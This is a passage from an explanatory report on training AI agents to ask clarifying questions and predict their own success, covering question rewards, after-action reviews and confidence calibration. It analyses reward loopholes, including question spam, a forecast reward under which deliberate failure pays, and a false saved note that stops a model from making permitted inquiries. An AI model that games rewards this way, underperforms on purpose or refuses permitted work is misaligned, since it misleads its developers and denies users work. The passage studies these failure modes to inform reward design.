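The agent solved more tasks even though the reward did not depend on success. This makes sense, because it could almost never solve these tasks without the missing facts. With 30 test tasks of each kind, however, the agent solved only about four more database questions and two more software problems.

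Training on one kind of task also improved the agent's questions on the other. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. But part of the improvement could have come from learning something simpler, that a HiL-Bench task calls for several narrow questions. Both kinds of task use the same question tool and judge, and each task has three to five gaps. A test that included tasks with no gaps would help to separate the two explanations.

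### Question spam

An agent that earns a reward for useful questions may ask a great many in the hope that some of them count. The HiL-Bench reward discourages this. For a task with five gaps, an agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of the gaps earns

4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6.

An agent that asks four questions and finds three gaps earns 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.4. One that asks ten questions and finds all five gaps earns 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.0, so the reward still favors asking many questions.

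The reward also implies a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, each new gap earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a wasted question loses 0.1. A question with a probability q of finding a new gap is worth asking if

0.55q > 0.1(1 − q),

which means that q must be above about 15%. A well-trained agent would therefore accept more than five wasted questions for each gap it found. A poor questioner, whose questions find a gap less than 15% of the time, would earn most by staying silent.

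AskBench's reward has a different loophole. As written, the formula gives 0.8 for asking about any checklist item, even one the user has already supplied. This may help explain why unnecessary questions increased with training. A second version of the model, trained to correct false claims in a user's question, asked an unnecessary question in 46% of its conversations about such claims.

If every training task has something missing, an agent can't fully learn when not to ask, even with a penalty for wasted questions. Developers could include some requests with nothing missing, where any question would lose the agent 0.1 under the HiL-Bench formula.

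### Users who know what is missing

The simulated users in these experiments make asking easier than it would be with real people. In AskBench and HiL-Bench, the user has the exact list of facts that the researchers removed. If a simulated user reveals the whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", an agent can learn to ask that instead of working out what it needs to know. The information-gain experiments therefore used a strict user that revealed facts only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

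A strict user can also reveal too much. When HiL-Bench's tool replies "irrelevant question", the agent learns that it doesn't need the fact it asked about. A real colleague might instead give an opinion, guess or say they don't know.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model to consider whether the user could answer a question. They created variants of 500 software problems by removing different types of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour. On 700 of these variants, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and similar details were most strongly associated with success, followed by details of how to make the change, though the estimates were too uncertain to establish a firm order.

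The researchers then compared questions that users could answer with questions they couldn't. Users could more easily answer questions about behaviour they had observed, such as the web address shown in an error message. They were less likely to know which part of the program's internal logic had failed.

These findings determined the rewards for CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes questions before a coding agent starts work. The agent solved 36.8% of the problems with answers to CLARITI's questions, the same as with answers to GPT-5's. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

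Even here, the original problem description stands in for the user's knowledge. A question counts as answerable if that description contains the answer, but a real user might know more than they wrote or have forgotten some of it. In Zhou's experiment, real people often failed to mention the fact that would have corrected a plan, which suggests that an agent trained on ideal users could overestimate how much it will learn by asking.

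### A separate agent that looks for gaps

Developers can also improve an agent's questions without training it. In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the work between one agent that edits the code and another that follows its progress and looks for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the incomplete software problems, as mentioned earlier, while a single agent that could also ask questions solved 61.2%.

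*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study, reports that an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8% of the incomplete problems, while an agent with the complete descriptions solved 70.4%. The two-agent system therefore closed nearly all of that gap. It asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it may already have committed to an approach.

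The same system built on Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% of the problems but asked many more questions. It questioned the user on 87% of tasks, averaging 8.7 questions each time, compared with 69% of tasks and 3.1 questions for the Claude version.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that the approach still often misses necessary questions. CONTRA looks for a wide range of possible questions and then filters them. With a limit of five questions, it struck a better balance between asking relevant questions and finding gaps than Edwards and Schuster's method on all four coding agents tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

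### Calibrated asking and calibrated forecasts

The abstract of *Ask or Assume* originally credited the two-agent system with "well-calibrated uncertainty". A later version changed this to "well-calibrated information-seeking behavior". The new wording is more accurate because the claim is that the system asks about complex problems but not simple ones.

The results support that claim. The Claude version asked nothing on 31.2% of the 500 tasks and solved 76.9% of those. The agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6% of the same tasks, a difference of one task, so the system seems to have lost almost nothing by not asking.

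Knowing when to ask is different from making calibrated success forecasts, which requires stated probabilities. A system could ask about exactly the right tasks and still forecast a 95% chance of success on each of them. If it solved 69.4% of them, it would be overconfident by nearly 26 points.

The decision to ask does carry some information about success. The percentages imply these counts for 500 tasks:

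| | Tasks | Solved without asking | Solved by the two-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System asked nothing | 156 | 121 | 120 |
| System asked at least one question | 344 | 153 | 227 |

If an agent's silence were treated as a high forecast of success and a question as a low one, the AUROC would be 0.64 for predicting which tasks the agent would solve without asking, but only 0.56 for predicting which tasks the two-agent system solved. Asking was a weaker sign of failure in the two-agent system because the answers made it possible to solve many tasks that would otherwise have failed. An agent's decision to ask is therefore closer to a provisional forecast than to a final one.

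### Rewarding success and forecasts together

To learn both skills, an agent needs a reward for completing tasks and a reward for accurate forecasts. Let Y be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let f be its final forecast. A simple combined reward is

R = Y + λ × [1 − (f − Y)²],

where λ (lambda) sets the importance of the forecast. The second part is the Brier reward that Hathidara used. The agent can't change Y by stating a different number, so an honest forecast still earns the most for any given piece of work.

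If the true chance of success is p and the agent forecasts p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p). Its expected reward is therefore

p + λ[1 − p(1 − p)] = p + λ(1 − p + p²).

The agent also influences p through the quality of its work, so developers need to check that doing better work always pays. The expected reward changes with p at the rate

1 + λ(2p − 1).

This rate is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − λ. If λ is at most 1, the rate is never negative, and the agent never gains by making success less likely. If λ is greater than 1, the rate is negative whenever p is below (λ − 1) ÷ (2λ). In that range, the agent gets a higher reward for doing slightly worse work, because failure becomes easier to predict.

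Deliberate failure can pay over an even wider range. An agent that fails on purpose and forecasts zero earns λ every time. This beats an honest attempt when

p + λ(1 − p + p²) < λ, or p < (λ − 1) ÷ λ.

The table shows the expected reward for honest forecasts at several chances of success.

| λ | Fail on purpose | p = 0.25 | p = 0.54 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 1.81 |
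| 2 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.79 | 3.63 |

With λ at 3, an agent that can't ask about the customer report would score higher by deliberately producing a useless report than by making its best guess, whereas with λ at 1 its best guess would always score higher.

Questions enter the formula as a penalty c for each one. If an answer raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁, asking pays when

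(p₁ − p₀) × [1 + λ(p₀ + p₁ − 1)] > c.

When λ is 0, the left side equals the gain in the chance of success, which is 0.36 for the customer report. When λ is 1, it rises to 0.36 × 1.44 ≈ 0.52 because the answer also makes the outcome more predictable. For the earlier task, where an answer raises the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.5, the same increase in λ lowers the left side from 0.45 to about 0.25 because the answer makes the outcome less predictable. The forecast reward therefore makes the agent more willing to ask when success is already fairly likely and less willing on hard tasks, even when λ is small enough to rule out deliberate failure. A smaller λ reduces this distortion but weakens the agent's incentive to forecast accurately.

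Under the combined reward, the agent can also gain by asking a question that doesn't improve its work. In the earlier variant where the agent can reach only purchase records, asking what "active" means lowers the expected Brier score by 0.194, so the question is worth 0.194λ to the agent. Developers who don't want the agent to interrupt people just to improve its forecasts would have to set c above that amount.

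None of the training methods in this section scores an agent's stated chance of success. Hathidara's method rewards both success and forecasts, but its agent has nobody to ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* comes closer to combining asking and forecasting, but it relies on prompting and doesn't train the agent. Some of its tasks have both a label for whether the request was incomplete and a record of whether the agent succeeded. Developers could use the label to teach an agent when to ask and the record to score its final forecast. Training the provisional forecast as well would again require some attempts in which the agent doesn't ask.

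## Reviewing finished tasks to learn what to ask

Developers can reward an agent for asking about a missing fact only if they already know which fact is missing. In ordinary work, the missing fact often becomes clear only when the user rejects the result. A review of the finished task can then identify what the agent lacked, so that it asks next time. People have long reviewed their own work, and one of the best-studied methods comes from the US Army.

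### After-action reviews

The Army began using after-action reviews in the mid-1970s, in training exercises with simulated combat. Before then, soldiers usually received a critique of their performance. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides a review into four parts:

1. what was supposed to happen, according to the commander's intent and the training objectives;
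2. what actually happened;
3. what went right or wrong;
4. how the unit should do the task next time, and who will make each change.

Everyone in a squad or platoon attends the review, but in larger units attendance may be limited to leaders and other key people. A leader or an outside observer runs the discussion with open-ended questions, using notes that record when each event happened. In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force (the soldiers who played the enemy) also explains their plan. This often supplies facts the unit lacked during the exercise, and the guide calls it critical to understanding why the unit succeeded or failed.

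A review can also be quick and informal. In the guide's example, a squad has just destroyed an enemy observation post. The soldiers go over the fight using pinecones to represent themselves, then apply what they learned as the exercise continues.

In an after-action review, soldiers work out for themselves what happened and why, instead of receiving a grade from one assessor. The leader tells them at the start that the review "does not evaluate success or failure". The soldiers still compare their work with written standards, and commanders use the findings to plan training. When something went wrong, they refer to "the platoon leader" instead of naming the person, which gives people less reason to hide mistakes. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) describes a newer manual that covers what should follow a review, such as retraining, revising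 procedures and sharing the lessons with other units.

### Effects on people's performance

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples, with a total size of 2,136. Reviews improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The average review took about 18 minutes.

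The paper describes the average effect as a 25% improvement, which matches a change in rank rather than a 25% rise in scores. A typical participant with reviews would do better than about 75% of people without them, instead of 50%.

The studies measured performance with simulator results, hospital records, game scores and ratings. The effect was 0.58 for objective measures and 1.07 for subjective ones. Many studies didn't assign people to groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the benefit. Reviews with a facilitator had a larger effect (0.75) than those without (0.25), but only two samples had no facilitator.

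A 2021 meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur found that after-action reviews had an average effect of 0.79. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, the analysis covered attitudes, knowledge and teamwork as well as task performance. Reviews worked particularly well when they used an objective record such as a video. Teams did better when they led their own reviews, while individuals did better when an expert led them.

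Neither meta-analysis included forecasting accuracy as an outcome. Keiser and Arthur did include confidence, but people can become more confident without predicting their results any better. Better performance can also improve calibration without improving forecasting. If an agent always forecasts 0.9 and a review raises its success rate from 0.54 to 0.7, the gap between its forecast and its success rate shrinks from 0.36 to 0.2, but its AUROC stays at 0.5.

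Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also excluded solitary reflection. They counted a review as a debrief only if it included information from another team member, an observer or an objective record. An agent that only rereads its own reasoning would not meet this definition. It would need a test result, a user's correction or a similar source, which can supply information the agent lacked, as the opposing commander does for soldiers.

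### Imagining failure in advance

*Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), by the psychologist Gary Klein, popularised a review held before the work starts. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, the team shares them, and the leader then strengthens the plan.

The evidence that premortems improve forecasts is thin. Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that people are 30% better at identifying reasons for an outcome if they imagine it has already happened. The experiment examined people's explanations but did not test whether these predicted real outcomes. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than several other ways of criticising it.

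Lower confidence would improve calibration for most agents, but it wouldn't necessarily make them better at telling successes from failures. GPT-5.2-Codex's results showed this when Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs.

A premortem could still help an agent find a question to ask. Before starting the report on active customers, the agent could imagine that the user has rejected it and list possible reasons. If one reason is that the user meant something else by "active", the agent can ask what the user means.

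### Reviews that update a robot's forecasts

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that can discuss its chances of success before, during and after a mission. For each action, the robot stores the conditions that must hold and a probability of success.

Before a mission, the robot finds a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. If it has a stored probability for the whole task, it uses that as its forecast. Otherwise it multiplies the probabilities of the steps, using 0.5 for any basic action it has never tried. A new task with four steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success, would get a forecast of 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. This assumes that the steps fail independently, which may be wrong if, say, they all depend on the same patch of floor being stable.

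During the mission, the robot monitors the necessary conditions and can report which step has failed. Afterwards it updates the success probabilities. For example, if it keeps a simple tally and an action has worked 9 times out of 10, a failure on the next attempt lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 9 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.82. Ideally, the robot also works out why it failed and whether another action would have been better. Frasca and colleagues demonstrated parts of this design on a small humanoid robot called Nao.

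This kind of review directly affects later forecasts. But a tally alone, like the feedback in the nine-contract experiment, can make an agent more cautious without helping it learn what to ask. For that, the agent needs to know why a particular attempt failed.

### A review procedure for agents

Software agents have an advantage over soldiers in that developers can often restart a task from exactly the same point, with no memory of the first attempt. A review can use this to test a suspected cause:

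1. Before work starts, the agent's software saves the request, the available files and facts, the agent's assumptions and its final forecast.
2. When the outcome is known, the reviewer compares the result with what the user wanted and lists possible causes, including lack of skill and bad luck.
3. If a fact may have been missing, the reviewer restarts the task several times with that fact added, several times with nothing added, and several times with an irrelevant fact of similar length.
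4. If only the missing fact repairs the result, the reviewer writes a question that would have obtained it and describes the requests to which the question applies.
5. The reviewer tries the question on other tasks, including some complete requests, and keeps it only if it helps.

Saving the forecast guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked people to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

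An agent reviewing a rejected report can see the user's complaint, so it could easily conclude that the request was obviously ambiguous. The saved forecast of 0.9 would show that it hadn't acted on any such doubt. The reviewer could also give a fresh copy of the agent only the saved information and ask what is missing. If the copy doesn't mention the definition of "active", a reminder to ask when uncertain probably won't be enough, and the agent needs a better way to notice the gap.

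### Testing whether the missing fact caused the failure

Step 3 is the removal test in reverse, starting from a failure and adding a fact. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, September 2026) used this approach to study agents that lose track of information.

Their agents worked through sequences of small operations in which later steps depended on earlier results. In one task, the agent alternated between storing values and recalling earlier ones. It could be asked for any of eight values, but its memory held only four. In another, it had to find the larger of two earlier results. The researchers compared three conditions for cases where a result the agent needed was no longer available.

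| Added to the agent's input | Accuracy, recalling a value | Accuracy, finding the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3% | 64.2% |
| An irrelevant value of the same length | 0% | 71.4% |
| The missing value | 100% | 100% |

The irrelevant value is a control. Adding any text makes the input longer and might prompt the agent to take more care. If an irrelevant value helped as much as the missing one, the researchers couldn't attribute the improvement to the missing information. In the recall task, agents did worse with the irrelevant value, probably because they gave it as the answer instead of guessing.

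Agents often found the maximum without the missing value, perhaps because the other number was larger. In a task like this, one successful rerun with the value restored would be weak evidence that the agent needed it.

Mehrotra and colleagues also ruled out a lack of skill by checking that agents could do the calculations when they had all the information. Without this check, a reviewer might supply a missing fact, see the agent still fail because it lacked the skill, and wrongly conclude that the fact wasn't needed.

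The first error in a task can be more informative than the last. In one 64-step run, the agent made 19 errors at steps where an input was missing. It got another 26 steps wrong because it applied the operation correctly to results that were already wrong. A reviewer who looked only at the final answer could easily blame one of those 26 steps.

Comparing many past tasks cannot replace rerunning one. In 3,592 runs, software agents failed more often on tasks that demanded more memory, but the association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for task length and difficulty.

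The missing values in these experiments were the agent's own earlier results. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested facts closer to those in everyday work, simulating 60-day periods in which AI assistants handled matters such as insurance, housing and employment. In one failed run, a Gemini model had not compared a buyout offer covering one campaign with a ledger listing three renewals.

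When the researchers restarted this run with both records in a table, the model succeeded in all three attempts, compared with none of three without the table. A second failed run gave the same result, but most results for a third were too uncertain to score. The researchers did not test an irrelevant table for comparison, so part of the benefit could have come from drawing the model's attention to the right issue.

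### The rejected customer report

Suppose the agent forecasts a 0.9 chance of success and reports how many customers bought something in the past 90 days. The user rejects the report without giving a reason. If 40 of 100 such requests fail because the user meant open accounts, and 6 fail because of ordinary mistakes such as a faulty query, the probability that the agent used the wrong definition is 40 ÷ 46, or about 87%.

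The user then explains that "active" meant customers with an open account. The saved record shows that neither the request nor the files contained this definition, and that the agent assumed "active" meant customers with recent purchases without asking. The reviewer restarts the task ten times in each condition.

| Added to the request | Expected successes in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| "The regional managers will read this report on Thursday." | 0 |
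| "Active customers are those with an open account." | 9 |

This pattern would confirm that the missing definition caused the failure. If the user had meant recent purchases and the agent had written a faulty query, about nine of the ten runs with nothing added would have succeeded.

The reviewer should add only what the user could have told the agent at the start. If the reviewer adds a list of the customers who belong in the report, a success shows only that the agent can copy the list.

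The agent can identify the cause correctly and still draw the wrong lesson from it. The table compares three possibilities for later, similar requests from other users.

| Lesson the agent keeps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| "Active" means open accounts | 0.36 |
| Ask which definition the user wants | 0.90 |

The second lesson is true of the user who complained, and the agent could save it as a fact about that user. If the agent applies the lesson to everyone, it does worse than before the review, because 60% of requests have the other meaning.

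A more useful lesson would be to ask for a definition whenever a report depends on a category, such as "active" or "top", that neither the request nor the files define. Without the last condition, the agent would interrupt users who had already supplied the definition.

Reviewing only failures would hide how often the agent takes this risk. It makes the same unsupported assumption in all 100 requests, and 54 of them succeed. Reviewing some successful reports would show that the agent guessed in those too.

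The saved records can also improve the agent's provisional forecasts. Records of many similar requests can show that the true chance of success without asking is 0.54, but one rejected report is not enough to show this.

### Repairing a task and learning from it

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that agents can benefit from written reviews. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a short reflection and read it before trying the same task again. Over repeated attempts, it completed 130 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. Because the agent was retrying the same tasks, this result doesn't show that its reflections would help with new ones.

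In October 2026, *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) tested both abilities. The agents learned by saving notes, revising a document of instructions, or updating the guidance their software gave them before each task. For each model, the researchers chose tasks it had failed three times in a row. The agents learned only from failures, and nobody told them whether they had succeeded or what the right answer was.

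When the agents retried a failed task after a review, they sometimes succeeded. Part of this may be luck, since an agent can fail three times in a row by chance. On new tasks, the agents improved little, and some got worse. Extending the experiment to 800 ALFWorld tasks didn't change this.

Many of the reviews gave the wrong cause or the wrong lesson. The table shows how often people found each of four kinds of error in reviews of customer-service tasks, where both models used the same learning method. A review could contain more than one kind.

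| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a harmful action as a success | Recommending an exhaustive search that used up the budget | 28% | 32% |
| Blaming the wrong cause | Overlooking that the agent was on the wrong category page | 44% | 39% |
| Distorting a lesson | Turning "go back before a new search" into "always go back" | 35% | 20% |
| Giving harmful advice | Telling agents to give up on a problem while repairs remain available | 33% | 27% |

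Even correct lessons often failed to transfer to new tasks. When the researchers kept only the lessons that people had verified, success on the original tasks rose modestly in all five set-ups. On new tasks, the final score in four of the five was no better than with no lessons. The lessons were too specific to the original tasks. Questions could also be too specific. For example, asking whether "active" means open accounts won't help an agent with a request about "top customers".

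Agents improved most on new tasks when they learned from successful attempts. Telling agents how their failed attempts had scored, or letting them investigate further after failing, also helped, but less. A successful attempt shows a complete sequence of actions that works, while a failed one may show only a single mistake. The successes came from easier tasks, though, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference.

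These experiments measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they learned to ask better questions. They still give a reason to test each new question on other tasks, as in step 5. SkillOpt, one of the three learning methods, similarly accepted a revision only if it improved results on a separate set of tasks. Its scores on new tasks fluctuated less than the other methods' scores, but its gains were also small.

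### Failures that a question can't fix

A review may find that the agent already had the information it needed. In OptionWorld, about half of the failures (1,038 of 2,096) happened after the assistant had got all the main facts in time. Some assistants saw a problem but didn't act, or stopped after a request went unanswered.

Zhang and colleagues tried two reminders on assistants that had stalled partway through a task. The general reminder was to review unfinished work, while the specific one listed following up, retrying and looking for another permitted approach. In each of two cases, the specific reminder led to a suitable action in one of three runs, and the general one in none of three. Only one of the two suitable actions led to success before the deadline. A difference of one run per case could easily be chance, and the reminders came during the work, so the results are weak evidence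 about reviews of finished tasks.

An agent may also lack the skill to use what a review finds. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots. The team collected notes on how its robot had failed and gave them to an AI monitor, which could have GPT-6 Astra take over briefly. On two tasks that required attaching parts precisely, the system scored zero in all eight tests, the same as the robot without the notes. After each intervention, control returned to a program that couldn't attach the parts.

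The team had more success when GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot throughout and practised first. The model could save a scene, try one step, check the result and start again. It also studied human demonstrations and wrote notes for later attempts. With only these notes, it succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts in a new layout. The notes came from methods that had worked during practice, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding about successful attempts. However, Larchenko and colleagues didn't test the notes separately from the rest of the practice.

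### Lessons that stop an agent from asking

An agent that learns the wrong lesson can do worse than one that learns nothing. In one OptionWorld run, a Qwen model requested a rent review on day 19, and the office rejected the request because the evidence didn't match the required procedure. The model guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to retry when it arrived. On day 24 the model was still waiting for that record, which the office had never asked for.

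Zhang and colleagues then tested the effect of a false note directly by giving Qwen3-Max one that wrongly prohibited it from contacting anyone about a matter. With this note, the model made a permitted inquiry in only 5 of 60 runs. When they corrected the note to allow questions but not commitments, it made the inquiry in all 60. It made no attempts at contact in 360 comparison runs where contact really was forbidden, so it hadn't simply become more willing to contact people.

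An agent that saves lessons should therefore keep the evidence for each one with it. If the note about the rent review had included the office's reply, a later review could have shown that the reply didn't mention a missing record.

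## Whether asking makes forecasts more accurate

An agent can learn to ask useful questions without learning to predict its own success any better. The argument that asking improves forecasts has four premises:

1. The agent identifies an input that its success depends on.
2. It asks about that input and gets a true answer.
3. It uses the answer in its work.
4. It revises its forecast by the right amount.

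The earlier experiments on noticing gaps, asking and using replies give mixed support to the first three premises. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, also reports mixed results. Under a conservative policy on asking, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of tasks with an ambiguous target and none of the complete ones. Under the same policy, GPT-5.4 never asked about tasks that left out the metric for judging the result. Even when given the missing detail, most agents succeeded less often than on complete tasks.

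That last result also matters for the fourth premise, because an agent that gets an answer but uses it poorly will be overconfident if it then forecasts its usual success rate on tasks with no missing context.

### The right size of a revision

For the report on active customers, the agent has a 0.6 chance of interpreting the request correctly and, if it does, a 0.9 chance of producing a correct report, so its chance of success is 0.54.

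The user's answer raises the first probability to 1 and leaves the second at 0.9. An agent that had allowed for the ambiguity should therefore raise its forecast from 0.54 to 0.9. If it acts on replies 80% of the time and otherwise counts recent purchases, it should raise the forecast only to 0.83.

An agent that overlooked the ambiguity already forecasts 0.9 and should not change its forecast when it learns the definition. If the extra information leads it to raise its forecast to 0.99, it becomes overconfident by 9 percentage points, even though the answer it received was true and useful.

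*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has the agent report something close to these two probabilities. The first is its confidence in its next action, given its current understanding of the task. The second is its uncertainty about whether the request is complete, and the agent asks for clarification when this uncertainty reaches a threshold. A good answer should lower the uncertainty about the request, but there is no reason to expect it to make the agent more confident in its technical skill.

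### Confidence as hints accumulate

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how models revise their confidence. The study gave four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families one hint at a time. In the GUESS task, the model had to name a city from exchanges such as "What continent is the city in?" and "Asia". In 20Q, it had to name something from the answers to yes-or-no questions. Two other tasks, GRACE and TrickMe, used quiz questions with increasingly specific clues.

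After each hint, the model gave its best guess, and the researchers measured its confidence in that guess in several ways:

- Stated score: the model gives a number from 0 to 100, either immediately or after reasoning.
- Self-consistency: the model answers many times, and the score is the share of answers that match the guess.
- P(True): the model chooses between "True" and "False" for its guess, and the score is the probability it assigns to "True".
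- P(SUFFICIENT): the model chooses whether the hints are sufficient to conclude that its guess is the only correct answer, and the score is the probability it assigns to "yes".

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped guesses by how much of the conversation the model had seen. The fourth hint of eight counts as halfway. Their measure, InfoECE, is the average gap across these stages:

InfoECE = (1 ÷ number of stages) × Σ |accuracy at stage − average confidence at stage|

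The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B in percentage points, where lower is better.

| Measure of confidence | 20Q | GUESS | GRACE | TrickMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated score, no reasoning | 59.6 | 65.5 | 39.1 | 47.5 |
| Self-consistency | 33.0 | 56.9 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| P(True) | 67.8 | 80.0 | 37.0 | 35.6 |
| P(SUFFICIENT) | 13.1 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 23.2 |

On GUESS, P(SUFFICIENT) had an InfoECE of 5.27, while every other method scored above 50. Having the model reason before giving a score didn't help, and that method's InfoECE was 70. The model named the right city in only 19% of its guesses, so most of the methods were far too confident.

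P(SUFFICIENT) did less well with other models. For Qwen2.5-72B, its InfoECE was 28 on GUESS and 46 on 20Q, where P(True) did slightly better. P(SUFFICIENT) also measures whether the hints are sufficient, which is different from the chance of a correct guess. If the hints fit three cities equally well, a model that judged sufficiency perfectly would give a score of zero, which is too low as a forecast because the model has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

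InfoECE also can't measure discrimination, because it compares only averages at each stage. If 20% of guesses halfway through are right, a method that always reports 20% confidence at that stage has no error, even though it gives right and wrong guesses the same confidence. The low score on GUESS is therefore evidence that P(SUFFICIENT) corrected the average confidence, not that it identified which guesses were right.

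### Whether confidence should always rise

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also measured how consistently confidence rose during a conversation. They used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every pair of turns:

τ = (pairs where confidence rose − pairs where it fell) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means that confidence rose at every turn, and a τ of 0 means that it had no overall trend. For Llama 3.1 70B on GUESS, τ was 0.82 with P(SUFFICIENT) but only 0.03 with either P(True) or self-consistency.

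Good information raises confidence in the best guess on average, but a particular answer can rightly lower it, so a steady rise is not always correct. Suppose a model trying to identify a city gives Jakarta a probability of 0.5 and ten other Indonesian cities 0.05 each. If it learns that the city is not a capital, the ten remaining cities each have a probability of 0.1, so its confidence in its best guess should fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If it learns that the city is a capital, its confidence should rise to 1. The two answers are equally likely, so its average confidence after asking is 0.55, slightly above where it started.

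The models seemed to recognise the right city better than their confidence in their own guesses suggested. When the researchers measured the 70B model's confidence in the correct city at every turn, τ for self-consistency rose from 0.03 to 0.63. A deployed agent can't use this measure because it doesn't know the correct answer.

### Placebo turns

Confidence might rise during a conversation just because the conversation gets longer. To test this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the latest hint with a placebo, an exchange that added no useful information. For GUESS, one placebo was the question "Are there roads in the city?" with the answer "Yes". The table gives average confidence on GUESS for several models and methods.

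| Model and method | Before the turn | After a placebo | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) | 73.6% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, P(True) | 52.0% | 66.6% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, P(True) | 88.2% | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, P(SUFFICIENT) | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, P(SUFFICIENT) | 65.0% | 53.2% | 52.0% |

Telling the smallest Llama model that a city has roads, a placebo hint, raised its P(True) by 12 points, more than a real hint did. A placebo hardly changed the 70B model's P(True), so the problem doesn't affect every model.

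P(SUFFICIENT) often fell after a placebo, which the researchers count in its favour. A fall is better than a rise, but a useless exchange removes none of the earlier evidence, so a well-calibrated forecast should stay about the same. For Qwen2.5-72B, P(SUFFICIENT) also fell after a real hint, by slightly more than after a placebo. Confidence changed significantly after real hints in 27 of the 40 combinations of model, method and game, and after placebos in 18.

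The form of the information can also affect a forecast. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a short summary of the same hints, accuracy changed by less than one point on average, but the 70B model's P(SUFFICIENT) on 20Q fell from 35% to 15%. Software that summarises an agent's conversation to save space could therefore change the agent's forecast while leaving its chance of success about the same.

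These experiments test only how models revise their confidence. The researchers prepared the conversations in advance, so the models did not choose what to ask. They also kept only conversations in which a model eventually reached the right answer, and the hints were always helpful. Each score measured confidence in an answer, such as the name of a city, rather than in completing a task, and an agent that knows exactly what "active customers" means can still write a faulty query.

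### Replies that mislead

The second premise requires true answers, but users can be wrong, and a wrong reply can damage both the work and the forecast. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that answered a factual question and then received a user message meant to persuade it to change its answer. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on three sets of questions. The last column shows the ECE when a small additional network estimates confidence from the model's internal state.

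| Questions | First answer | After persuasion | After persuasion, with the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.4% | 26.4% | 2.3% |
| SciQ | 7.3% | 21.6% | 6.4% |
| Natural Questions | 24.1% | 35.0% | 6.1% |

The model changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. On average, in 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. An agent that became more confident after every reply would likewise become more confident in some wrong answers.

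The trained network removed most of the calibration error, partly because the researchers trained it to match the success rate at each turn. It could do this largely by learning that answers are less reliable after persuasion. On TriviaQA, the Brier score improved only from 0.222 to 0.200, so the network probably did more to correct the average forecast than to identify which answers were wrong.

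The misleading messages in this experiment were not replies to the model's questions. False information can also come from a document the agent looks up. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Instructing the models to abstain did not solve the problem.

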